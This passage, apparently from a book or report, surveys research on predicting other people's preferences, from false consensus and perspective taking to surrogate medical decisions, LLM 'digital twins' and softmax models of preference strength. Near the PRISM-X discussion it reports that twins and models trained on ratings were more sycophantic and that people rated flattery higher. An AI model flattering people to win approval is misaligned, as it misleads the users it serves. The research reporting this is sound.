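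These results fit the theory but don't exclude others. The psychologist Dale Barr suggested that people's own knowledge influences their judgement of others and that they then fail to remove all of that influence, which would also produce larger errors under time pressure. Participants in the experiments judged what other people notice or understand, not what they want. Epley and colleagues expect their account to apply less to family and close friends, because people may simply remember their views.

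### When projection is reasonable

In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would. The researchers called this the false consensus effect, the tendency to see one's own choices as common.

Robyn Dawes pointed out that a perfectly rational person would do much the same. Suppose Ana has no idea what share p of people like a new pastry, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She then tries it and likes it. By Bayes' rule, each value of p becomes more probable in proportion to p, and the share she should now expect is

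∫ p² dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Someone who tried it and disliked it should expect one third of people to like it. The two would differ by 33 percentage points without either having made a mistake, and Ross's students differed by only 29. Their estimates therefore don't show that they relied too much on their own choices.

Projection becomes an error when people have other evidence and don't give it enough weight. If k out of n people like the pastry, counting Ana, the same calculation gives an expected share of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose she learns that 20 randomly chosen people all liked it. She should expect 96% of people to like it (22/23) if she does too, and 91% (21/23) if she doesn't, so her own taste should change her estimate by only about 4 points. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement tested a case like this in 1994 and found that people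 still relied too heavily on their own answers, even when 20 others had been unanimous. They also gave their own answer more weight than another person's, although each is a single observation. Teaching them about the bias did not remove the bias.

For people who are alike, projecting too little can reduce accuracy as much as projecting too much. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own. Suppose a husband and wife agree on 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions. If he answers for her by giving his own opinions, he gets 15 right. If he changes six answers because he thinks she differs, but she differs on only two of them, he loses four correct answers, gains two and ends up with 13. Changing his answers improves his score only if she disagrees with him on more than half of the ones he changes.

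### Does trying harder to take someone's perspective help?

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments to test whether people judge others more accurately when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Of 336 people who were given descriptions of eight of the tasks, 68% expected the instruction to help.

In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers from pictures and videos. They tried to identify emotions from faces, eyes or body postures, and to spot fake smiles and lies. In the next nine, they mostly predicted the answers of a romantic partner or of someone they had just met. The topics included films, jokes, paintings, activities such as bowling and washing up, and opinions such as whether the other person would like to spend a year in London or Paris. One of the nine used a simulated performance review between a manager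 and a senior partner. In every experiment, the researchers compared people who received the instruction with people who could use any method.

Across all 25 experiments, the instruction made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. A typical person who followed it would have scored below about 59% of those who didn't receive it. The effect was inconsistent across experiments, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction didn't help. People did try to follow it. In the first fifteen experiments, they reported trying harder to take the other person's view, and they generally took longer to answer.

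The instruction did make people less egocentric in a task designed to measure egocentrism. Participants read about a girl who puts her violin in one box and doesn't see her sister move it to another, then estimated where the girl would look for it. Those told to imagine being the girl were less likely to expect her to look in the box her sister had moved it to. When people predicted the preferences of partners or new acquaintances, however, the instruction made them project their own preferences only slightly less, and the difference could have been due to chance. Eyal and colleagues also told some participants to assume that the other person saw things exactly as the participants themselves did. This made predictions much more egocentric but not significantly less accurate, which fits Hoch's finding about couples.

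Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Telling people to imagine the other person's position slightly lowered their confidence when they judged strangers from pictures and videos, but had no clear effect on it when they predicted the preferences of partners and new acquaintances. In the experiments on predicting preferences, people were very overconfident with or without the instruction.

In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the questions, but still had to turn what they heard into a number on the scale.

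| What the predictor did beforehand | Average error in points | Answers exactly right | Answers they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the questions (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the questions | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about half the questions improved predictions only for that half, because the researchers had chosen largely unrelated opinions. Asking about all of them nearly doubled the number of exact answers, but people reported similar confidence whichever method they had used.

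Unsurprisingly, people predict an answer better after hearing it. The experiment also counted the partner's own rating as the truth, so it couldn't detect whether people misreported what they wanted, as Ana may have done with her doctor. People in the comparison groups were already thinking about someone else's mind, presumably often by imagining it. The experiments therefore show that telling people to imagine more doesn't improve their predictions, but not that they would predict as well without imagining at all. Eyal and colleagues mention that a politician might still benefit from the instruction if she would otherwise forget to consider what citizens think.

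*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* tested whether people ask others what they think without being told to. In its first study, participants predicted how happy another person would be with various ways of dividing money, and could message that person at any time. Only 12 of 46 asked anything, and those who did were no more accurate. In the other two studies, which were about product prices and attitudes, most participants asked something, and asking was associated with better predictions, but only 23% in one study and 12.5% in the other asked thoroughly. Confident people asked less, and telling participants that asking was the best strategy didn't make them ask more. Because participants chose whether to ask, those who asked may have differed from the others in other ways.

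Putting people in the other person's actual situation works better than having them imagine it. Haotian Zhou and colleagues asked people to guess someone's emotional reactions to a series of pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate than those who watched a video of the person's face, because their own reactions to the same pictures were a good guide. People tended to overestimate how much they could read from the face. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, conclude from the wider literature that perspective taking improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

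### Imagining a state one isn't in

Someone who has just eaten has trouble imagining what it is like to be hungry, which psychologists call an empathy gap. According to Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, people judge how someone in a different emotional situation would react by first predicting how they themselves would react in it, then adjusting for differences between themselves and the other person. An error in predicting their own reaction therefore carries over to their judgement of the other person.

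In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers whose snack would arrive at a time of day when they were usually hungry, 78% chose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when choosing, compared with 56% if they had recently eaten. Their hunger when choosing was irrelevant to what they would want a week later. In a 2006 study by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein, sexually aroused male students rated themselves more likely to take sexual risks than did those who were calm when they answered.

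People's current physical state also affects how they judge others. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym, either before or after they exercised, whether hikers lost without food or water would be bothered more by hunger or thirst. Those who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst. This seems to support simulation more than the theory view, because a person's general knowledge about hikers doesn't change during a workout.

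Ownership creates a similar gap. People tend to value a thing more simply because they own it, and Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, find that non-owners fail to appreciate this. A buyer who would pay $4 for a mug may think an owner asking $7 is greedy, when she really does value it that much. Dunning and colleagues add that people find it hard to learn about this effect and that the misunderstanding can lead to hostility.

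### Forecasting one's own feelings

People also make mistakes when they imagine their own future, even though they know their own tastes well. They tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, which psychologists call the impact bias. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, cite examples ranging from failed driving tests to chronic illness. This may be because people focus on the event and forget that the rest of life will go on, or because they don't foresee how well they will adapt. For health conditions, exercises that drew people's attention to adaptation reduced the bias, while exercises meant to widen their focus had little effect.

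In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested the alternative of relying on someone who had already been through the event. Female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the other woman's report halved the average error. Even so, 75% of the women thought the profile would have been the better guide.

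The comparison included only 25 women, and the two groups had different evidence. A woman who has met the man knows how he behaves in person, which a profile can't show. All the women also saw both kinds of information before the date, so the earlier rating could have influenced how much they enjoyed it, which would have made the rating look more accurate than it was.

A second experiment partly addresses the point about evidence. Gilbert's team told 88 students that someone would classify their personality from a story they wrote, and asked them to predict how they would feel. Half first read full descriptions of the possible results. The rest knew only how one other student had felt after getting an unflattering result. All the students then got that same result, and the second group's average error in predicting their feelings was 63% smaller. The descriptions gave the first group nearly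 everything they needed to imagine the event, but they still predicted their reactions poorly.

Gilbert and colleagues, quoted in Bownds's *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), say that a stranger's report is a better guide than one's own imagination if people differ little from each other and imagine badly, and a worse guide if they differ a lot and imagine well. They admit that nobody knows which is more typical of everyday life. Reports from people who gave up pastries might predict how Ana would feel after a month without them, but other people's reports would be less useful for choosing between two fillings.

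Outside a laboratory, people usually have a description of a situation as well as a report from someone who has experienced it. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people without experience of kidney disease to predict how happy they would be after a year of living with a medical condition. Some read about kidney disease and dialysis, some learned only that ten patients with an unnamed condition rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, and some got both. Those who read only the description predicted the least happiness. Those given only the patients' rating came closest to 6.5 but still predicted less, and those given both fell in between. People therefore used the rating but discounted it, especially when they could also imagine the illness. Walsh and Ayton could not check these predictions directly and assumed that participants would have reacted like the ten patients.

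### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can no longer communicate, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how often relatives and other chosen representatives answer this question accurately. In these studies, patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and their representatives predicted the patients' answers. Across 2,595 pairs and more than 19,000 predictions, the representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

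An accuracy of 68% is better than the 50% expected from guessing at random whether a patient would accept or refuse treatment, but that is a low standard. William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that assuming each patient wanted what most patients want was about as accurate as asking the patient's chosen representative. Relatives may know a patient well without knowing the facts that would show whether her wishes differ from the majority's.

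Representatives also project their own wishes onto the patient. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that representatives' predictions were closer to the treatment they would want for themselves than to what the patient wanted. Some of this projection may be sensible, for the same reason as in Hoch's couples, but it means that two children who would want different treatment for themselves could give a doctor opposite accounts of what their mother wants.

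Eyal and colleagues' results suggest that relatives should ask patients about their wishes while they still can, but asking has helped less with treatment wishes than with opinions about London and Paris. In a 2001 trial by Peter Ditto and colleagues, older patients wrote advance directives, documents that record their treatment wishes, and some discussed them with their representative. No version of the directive, with or without discussion, made the representatives' predictions significantly more accurate. One possible reason is that a general conversation doesn't cover the specific situation that comes up later. Asking questions likewise improved couples' predictions only about the things they had asked.

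In a 2011 review, Wendler and Annette Rid found that at least a third of people who make treatment decisions for others suffer emotionally, often for months, and that doubt about having chosen correctly is common. In a 2014 review, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care are stable, but a substantial minority change their minds. Some of the 32% of predictions that were wrong may therefore reflect patients who would have answered differently on another day.

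The patients in these studies were also mostly predicting how they would feel about conditions they didn't have. If they overestimated how miserable those conditions would make them, as people tend to do with kidney disease, a relative who predicted their answers perfectly would repeat the mistake.

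## How well do AI systems predict a person's preferences by taking that person's place?

A program can infer someone else's preferences by using its own way of deciding as a model of theirs. In 2018, Roberta Raileanu and colleagues trained agents to play simple games in which each player had a hidden goal, such as a colour of coin to collect. Each agent had a policy, a rule that turns a situation and a goal into a move. To infer its partner's goal, the agent ran its own policy from the partner's position and searched for the goal that made the partner's moves most probable. The agent didn't need to learn a separate model of its partner, but the method relied on the partner playing much as the agent would have with the same goal.

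A year later, Bart Bussmann and colleagues used a similar swap to make agents less harmful. Their empathic version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the reward an agent could expect in its neighbour's place and counts this alongside the agent's own reward. In two small simulated worlds, the agents did less damage to others. The method makes sense for things that are bad for nearly everyone, such as injury. For anything else, it risks repeating Ben's mistake with the raisins, because it uses the agent's own rewards to value the neighbour's position.

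A language model has learned from text by a huge number of people, so it has more to draw on than one set of rewards. But it still gives a default answer when the prompt contains nothing about the person. The main question is how far information about Ana moves the answer from this default towards hers.

### How a language model stands in for a person

The simplest method is a demographic prompt, in which a developer instructs the model to answer a question as a woman of Ana's age, region, education, income and politics. The model can use whatever it has learned about such people, but it cannot distinguish Ana from anyone else who fits the description.

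A digital twin is a language model that answers as one real person, using data about her. The developer puts the data, such as an interview transcript or her answers to hundreds of survey questions, in the prompt before the new question. Another option is to include some of her past judgements, such as which of two texts she preferred and why, and have the model judge a new pair as she would. This combines inferring preferences from choices with imagining the person's position. The developer uses her observed choices as evidence but, instead of fitting a utility function to them, has the model answer in her place.

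It is unclear whether a language model does anything like simulating Ana or only applies general knowledge about people. Either way, researchers can compare its answers with hers.

### The favourable results

Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported the best-known result in 2024, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and the researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words long, in a language model's prompt to create an agent simulating that person. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Because they didn't always give the same answers, the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. The average score was 85%. An agent would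 get that score if, for example, it matched 68% of the answers of a participant who repeated 80% of her own.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives figures from a later version of the study. On the same survey, agents scored 83% with the interview alone, 86% with survey answers added and 74% with only demographic facts. They scored 80% on a personality questionnaire and 66%, their lowest score, on economic games, in which people make decisions about money. Of the three tests, the games come closest to observed choices.

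In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. They built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model some of that person's answers. The twins predicted answers left out of the prompt with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. The twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the participants.

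Dividing a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency is reasonable, because no method can predict answers that change at random. But a model can still score high mostly by predicting answers that nearly everyone gives. In the later version of Park's study, the model scored only nine points higher with the two-hour interview than with a few demographic facts.

The prompt may also already contain the answers. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, point out that Park's interviews and the survey both covered politics, values and family background. If Ana has already told the interviewer how she votes, her agent only has to find the answer in the transcript. Finding it could be useful to an assistant that has the transcript, but it is weak evidence that the assistant could predict what she wants in a situation she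 has never discussed.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on questions further from the data in the prompt. Their team, which included several of the people who had built Twin-2K-500, invited that dataset's participants back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and false news, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers put each person's full survey record in a prompt for GPT-4.1, had the model answer the same new questions, and compared its answers with the person's on 164 outcomes specified in advance.

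They measured accuracy as 1 minus the error divided by the range of the scale. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 if there is no such relationship.

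| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the full survey record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Answers to 500 questions improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts by only 0.002, which could be due to chance. Random answers score 0.629 because few errors are as large as the whole scale. Of the distance between random and perfect answers, GPT-4.1 covered 28% with no information about the person and 32% with her full record. (The correlation of 0.08 without personal data arises because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

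Accuracy can be high while correlation is low if people's answers are close together. Suppose three of Ana's colleagues rate a new pastry 4, 5 and 6 out of 7. A model that predicts 5 for all of them has an average accuracy of 0.89 but doesn't show who likes the pastry most. A model that predicts 5, 6 and 7 has a lower accuracy of 0.83 but a correlation of 1. The second model is more useful to a baker who wants to give the last pastry to whoever would like it most, while the first is more useful for deciding whether a colleague would like the pastry at all.

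Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A twin that predicted the most typical answers for everyone could do well on that measure, since most people's answers rise and fall together across questions. An assistant meant to learn what is particular to Ana needs to pass the other test.

A correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence, and leaves about 96% of the variation between people unexplained. It seems to be this low partly because the survey records contain limited information about these answers, however a model uses them. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model for each question, using the survey records of up to 650 participants and their actual answers to that question, and its correlation with the other participants' answers still stayed below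 0.29. The twins needed no one's answers to the new questions, yet their correlation matched that of a conventional model trained on about 180 people. Their accuracy matched that of one trained on only about 75.

### How the twins' answers differ from people's

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The most widespread is insufficient individuation, in which twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 0.25 of the scale from the answer of the person it represented, but only 0.18 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave without personal data. People make a similar error when they judge others by starting from their own view and adjusting too little, but the twins start from the model's default answer.

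Predictions should be least accurate for people whose answers are far from the default. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's social-media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models were more accurate for people with middling scores than for very shy or very outgoing people, whom they often placed near the middle too.

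The next distortion is stereotyping. The answers of twins given the full survey record differed by 0.13 of the scale from those of twins given only demographic facts, and by more from those of the people themselves. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins' answers depend heavily on demographics and little on the rest of the record. That seems partly right, but two outputs of the same model would probably resemble each other anyway, and people's answers contain random variation that no twin could match. The full record also raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20, so the model must have used some of the other answers.

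Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, a disparity the researchers call representation bias. A service that relied on twins to predict what its users want would therefore tend to be less accurate for poorer users, even if it had the same amount of data about everyone.

Some errors were systematic. Compared with the people they represented, twins were more likely to think that others are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising. They also reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Twins' answers correlated less with people's own on questions where some answers were more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed to favour those answers. Ana's twin might repeat what she told her doctor about sugar,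 even if her purchases suggest otherwise.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to know all the answers to factual questions. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes people more likely to choose the better version. Twins did show the expected human bias when a study used a famous experiment, probably because the model had learned about the experiment from its training data. For example, they showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing, on a well-known question about organ donation but not on a new test. A researcher who tested twins only on famous experiments would overestimate how well they reproduce human biases.

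A hyper-rational twin may be a poor estimate of Ana's considered judgement, even though it makes fewer mistakes than she does. Her considered judgement has to start from what she values, and the twins' values also differed from people's. If her twin chooses fruit, it may have corrected her impatience, or it may have given the answer GPT-4.1 would give for almost anyone. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies of people.

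### Ranking chatbots on someone's behalf

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twins could predict which AI systems people prefer. In 2023, 1,500 people rated answers from language models and described their values and what they wanted from AI. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned and chatted with four models without knowing which was which. In each trial, a participant discussed one topic with all four models and then ranked them.

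The researchers then gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and stated wishes for AI, and had it rank the models as that person. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations. In the other, it received only the topic and held the conversations itself before ranking the models.

Both versions predicted the preferences of the group as a whole well. The researchers estimated how strongly people favoured each model overall and did the same for the twins. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held conversations of its own. But each correlation is based on only four models, and the twins that read the real conversations put the two most popular models in the wrong order.

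The results for individuals were much weaker. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Four models form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

| Who ranked the models | Rank agreement with the participant | Same favourite | Ranked the model in the first position best | Ranked the model in the last position best |
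|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 0.57 | 69% | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, reading their conversations | 0.22 | 40% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% | 45% | 7% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

An agreement of 0.22 means that the twin put about 3.7 of the six pairs in the participant's order, where random ranking would get 3. The participants' own figure of 0.57, or about 4.7 pairs, measures how well their rankings matched the scores out of 100 they gave the same conversations in the same session. They would probably have agreed with themselves less if they had repeated the task two weeks later, when their first answers were no longer fresh in their minds, so the table may overstate how far the twins fell short of capturing people's stable preferences. The twins' low agreement is still a problem for anyone who wants to use them to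 choose for one person.

Position bias helps explain how twins could be right about the group but wrong about individuals. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it was six times as likely to rank a model best if that model came first in the prompt as if it came last. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias favoured each model about equally often and mostly cancelled out over 1,855 trials, but it could still decide the result of any single trial. Having the model rank the same options several times in different orders could reduce the problem, but it would not give the model knowledge it lacks about the person.

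The twins also talked about different subjects from the people they represented. They tended to bring up subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real participants raised abortion, immigration to the UK and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Choosing a subject also expresses a preference, and the information in the prompts was not enough to predict it. People's conversations varied most when the subject was emotional wellbeing, but the twins' conversations about it were still much alike. Another language model rated both groups from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreeing too readily. The twins averaged 3.4 and people 1.2.

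### Training on ratings or describing the person

The experiment's four models also allow a direct comparison between learning from recorded choices and describing a person in a prompt. One was an ordinary version of Llama, an openly available language model. Kirk and colleagues trained a second copy on all participants' pooled 2023 ratings, and a third on the same ratings with ten learned inputs added for each person, which could capture what was distinctive about her ratings. Both kinds of training make preferred answers more probable, using the same assumption about choice as the Bradley-Terry model. The fourth model was given the participant's demographic details in its prompt instead of this training, sometimes with a profile that GPT-4o had written from her earlier answers and conversations.

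| Model | Chosen as best after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with inputs for each person | 31.8% | 5.8 higher |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 higher |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | 3.6 lower |

Training on ratings worked better than describing the person, which was worse than doing nothing. But individual inputs added only 1.5 points beyond training on pooled ratings. People's preferences about AI answers may have a lot in common, even in a group from 52 countries. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may adapt to individuals indirectly. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer to questions about religion without information about who is asking.

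The table's comparison is less reliable than it looks because the models' answers differed in length. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by about 1.6. The trained models gave the longest answers and the model with the description gave the shortest. After adjusting for length, the researchers found no clear disadvantage from the description in people's choices and rankings, although the model with individual inputs still beat the ordinary one. They also used fairly small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so they caution against concluding that descriptions never work. This part of the experiment tested whether knowing about someone helps a model please her, not whether it helps the model predict her answers.

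Training also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on the ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6 points. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy raised a conversation's rating by about 2.3 points out of 100. This resembles the problem with social media feeds. Participants judged each conversation right after it ended, so the experiment cannot show whether they would be glad of the flattery after a year of it.

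### Do newer models and methods do better?

The highest figures come from Kinzinger and Hartmann, who built twins of 500 participants in a large German household survey. With all the available data in the prompt, Gemma 4 reached 78.8% accuracy and Qwen 3 reached a correlation of 0.59, which is three times the average in the 19-study test. Accuracy rose with more personal data. In one series of tests with Qwen 3, it was about 65% with none, 71% with basic demographic facts and 76% with answers to 728 further questions.

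However, few of the questions behind these figures were about preferences. The researchers randomly chose 183 questions to predict, and only seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others were about jobs, housing, income and migration, where one fact often implies another. A model given someone's working hours and job title has a good chance of guessing her income. Her working hours are much weaker evidence of whether she would rather have more pay or a shorter week.

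Deng, Liu and colleagues found that interviews only slightly improved AI twins' predictions about marketing material that the interviews hadn't mentioned. They interviewed 293 American homeowners about windows and doors, then showed them real advertisements from a manufacturer. Given only demographic facts, a small version of Gemini 3.1 predicted their ratings with an accuracy of about 0.73. Adding the interview and answers to some questions about shopping habits raised this to about 0.74. About half the participants had talked to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, and the others had answered a fixed list. The follow-up questions produced about 50% more words but did not make the twins more accurate.

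Participants and twins also explained their ratings, which gives some idea of what went wrong. People often reacted quickly to an advertisement, while the twins' explanations were more deliberate, especially for pictures and videos. Twins were more accurate when their reasons resembled the person's, and when the prompt included that person's reaction to a similar advertisement. A single relevant choice may therefore improve predictions more than a long conversation about the subject.

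Selecting the relevant evidence can also help. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), a small version of GPT-5.4 predicted whether Twin-2K-500 participants would buy various products at the stated prices. With the full survey record, it was right about 57% of the time. The researchers then used a program to search for a shorter profile, based on 20 people's answers about 20 products. The resulting profile contained seven survey questions about two traits, how well people limit their spending and how much they dislike common brands, along with rules for when each trait matters. For 30 new people and 20 new products, using this profile raised accuracy to about 62%. The full-size GPT-5.4 and two other models, given the full record, did no better than the small model with the short profile. All of these predictions were well below the 85% rate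 at which people repeated their own answers when asked again.

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) compared ways of summarising the same survey records for two small versions of GPT-5.4. A profile divided into who the person is, how she makes decisions and what she values did about 1.2 percentage points better than the full record. Most of the gain came from the part about what she values, which included her budget, her attitude to risk and how she treats other people's interests. The improvement was mainly in predicting purchases, which made up a third of the test. When all 17 tasks were weighted equally, the overall gain was significant for only one of the two models.

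*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict a person's judgements from her earlier ones. In the study, 32 trained raters compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their decisions. The model was then given up to eight of a rater's judgements and predicted her verdict on other pairs, with neutral as an option. With eight examples and the rater's explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 58% of the time about which answer was less harmful, up from 48% without examples. For helpfulness, the figure rose from 50% to 56%. The explanations helped more than anything else, while records of how the rater had clicked through the page usually made predictions worse.

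Averaged over four models and all prompt types, however, the method was no more accurate than always guessing the rater's most frequent verdict. He and colleagues also found that when a rater disagreed with the majority, the models predicted her verdict correctly about 36% of the time. The researchers note that always following the majority would get none of these cases right. But picking one of the three possible verdicts at random would get 33% right, so 36% is weak evidence that the models had learned what was different about her.

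These studies mostly used small or older models, and none used the most capable systems available in late 2026. A more capable model may do better, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect size alone to be enough. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither clearly improved on GPT-4.1. Better data and better selection have produced more consistent gains, though these were mostly small in predicting attitudes or choices.

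### Predicting patients' treatment wishes

Relatives predict a patient's treatment wishes only about as well as a rule that assumes she wants what most patients want. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed that doctors use a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from what similar people say they would choose. Distress and personal wishes would not distort the model's estimate, as they can a relative's. Critics object that such a model treats the patient as a member of a group. Two women of the same age and religion may want different things, and even a correct prediction would not be based on the patient's own reasons.

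In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed predicting a patient's preferences by training a language model on her own writing, such as emails and social-media posts, and on records of her past medical decisions. They argued that this is feasible and ethically desirable, but did not build or test such a system. In the same year, Nolan, Balch and colleagues had language models recommend treatment for 50 invented patients, each with several invented sets of values. Experts gave the recommendations moderately good marks for reflecting those values. Because the patients were invented, the study could test only whether a model can apply values that someone has written down, not whether it can find out what a real patient wants.

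Evidence from digital twins suggests some caution about using AI to predict patients' wishes. Twins tend to give answers close to the model's default, but a personal predictor is most needed for patients whose wishes are unusual. Twins are also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, who may leave fewer written records. If social-media posts reveal little about someone's personality, they may reveal even less about whether that person would want a ventilator.

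A useful test would compare a personal predictor's accuracy with that of the patient's relatives and that of assuming the majority's choice, and report the results separately for patients who disagree with the majority. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would accept a treatment and 30 would refuse it. A doctor who assumes that everyone would accept is right 70 times. A predictor that correctly identifies 18 of the refusals and 56 of the acceptances is right 74 times. If it identifies only 11 of the refusals and the same 56 acceptances, it is right 67 times, and doctors would be right more often by assuming that everyone would accept. Even if doctors followed the more accurate predictor, they would withhold treatment from 14 people who wanted it, so its average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether they should use it.

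## How can the strength of one person's preferences be measured?

Suppose a doctor correctly predicts that a patient would refuse a ventilator. If a week on one would give her a good chance of going home, the doctor also needs to know how strongly she objects. Even a long, accurate record of what she has accepted and refused may not show this.

If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, the softmax model fits her choices equally well with a utility gap of 1 and β = 1, or a gap of 10 and β = 0.1, where β sets how consistently she picks the better option for a given gap. She may have a mild preference and choose fairly carefully, or a strong preference and choose erratically. Observing more choices between A and B would not distinguish these cases, because the choice frequencies depend only on the product of the gap and β, which is 1 in both.

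If we assume the wrong β for a person, our estimates of the relative strengths of her preferences can still be right, but only if her true β is the same for all her choices. People are probably more consistent when they choose lunch than when they choose health insurance. Suppose her β is 1 for lunches and 0.25 for insurance policies. If she picks the option she prefers 73% of the time both when choosing between two lunches and when choosing between two policies, her preference between the policies is four times as strong as her preference between the lunches.

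Frequencies also become less informative as preferences get stronger. With β = 1, someone picks the better option 99.3% of the time if the gap is 5 and 99.97% if it is 8. With either gap, she would most likely pick it every time in twenty choices. Many important choices happen only once, and Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, point out that a single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is or how likely the person is to choose the same way again.

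### Trading one good for another

One remedy is to raise the price of the better option until the person no longer favours it. If she picks A half the time when it costs 2 euros more than B, she values A 2 euros more than B. In the softmax model, a 50% share means the two options are equally good at those prices, whatever β is, so this estimate doesn't depend on how consistent she is. We can then work out her consistency too. If she picks A 73% of the time when the prices are equal, β times 2 euros must be 1, so her β is 0.5 per euro.

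The earlier estimate that Ben would ride an extra 5.4 minutes to avoid the climb on his way home assumed that β was 1. With β = 0.1, the same rides imply about 18 minutes. But if roadworks lengthen the river path from 14 minutes to 16 and Ben starts to take each route equally often, the climb must be as bad for him as the 6 minutes he saves by taking the 10-minute hill road, whatever β is.

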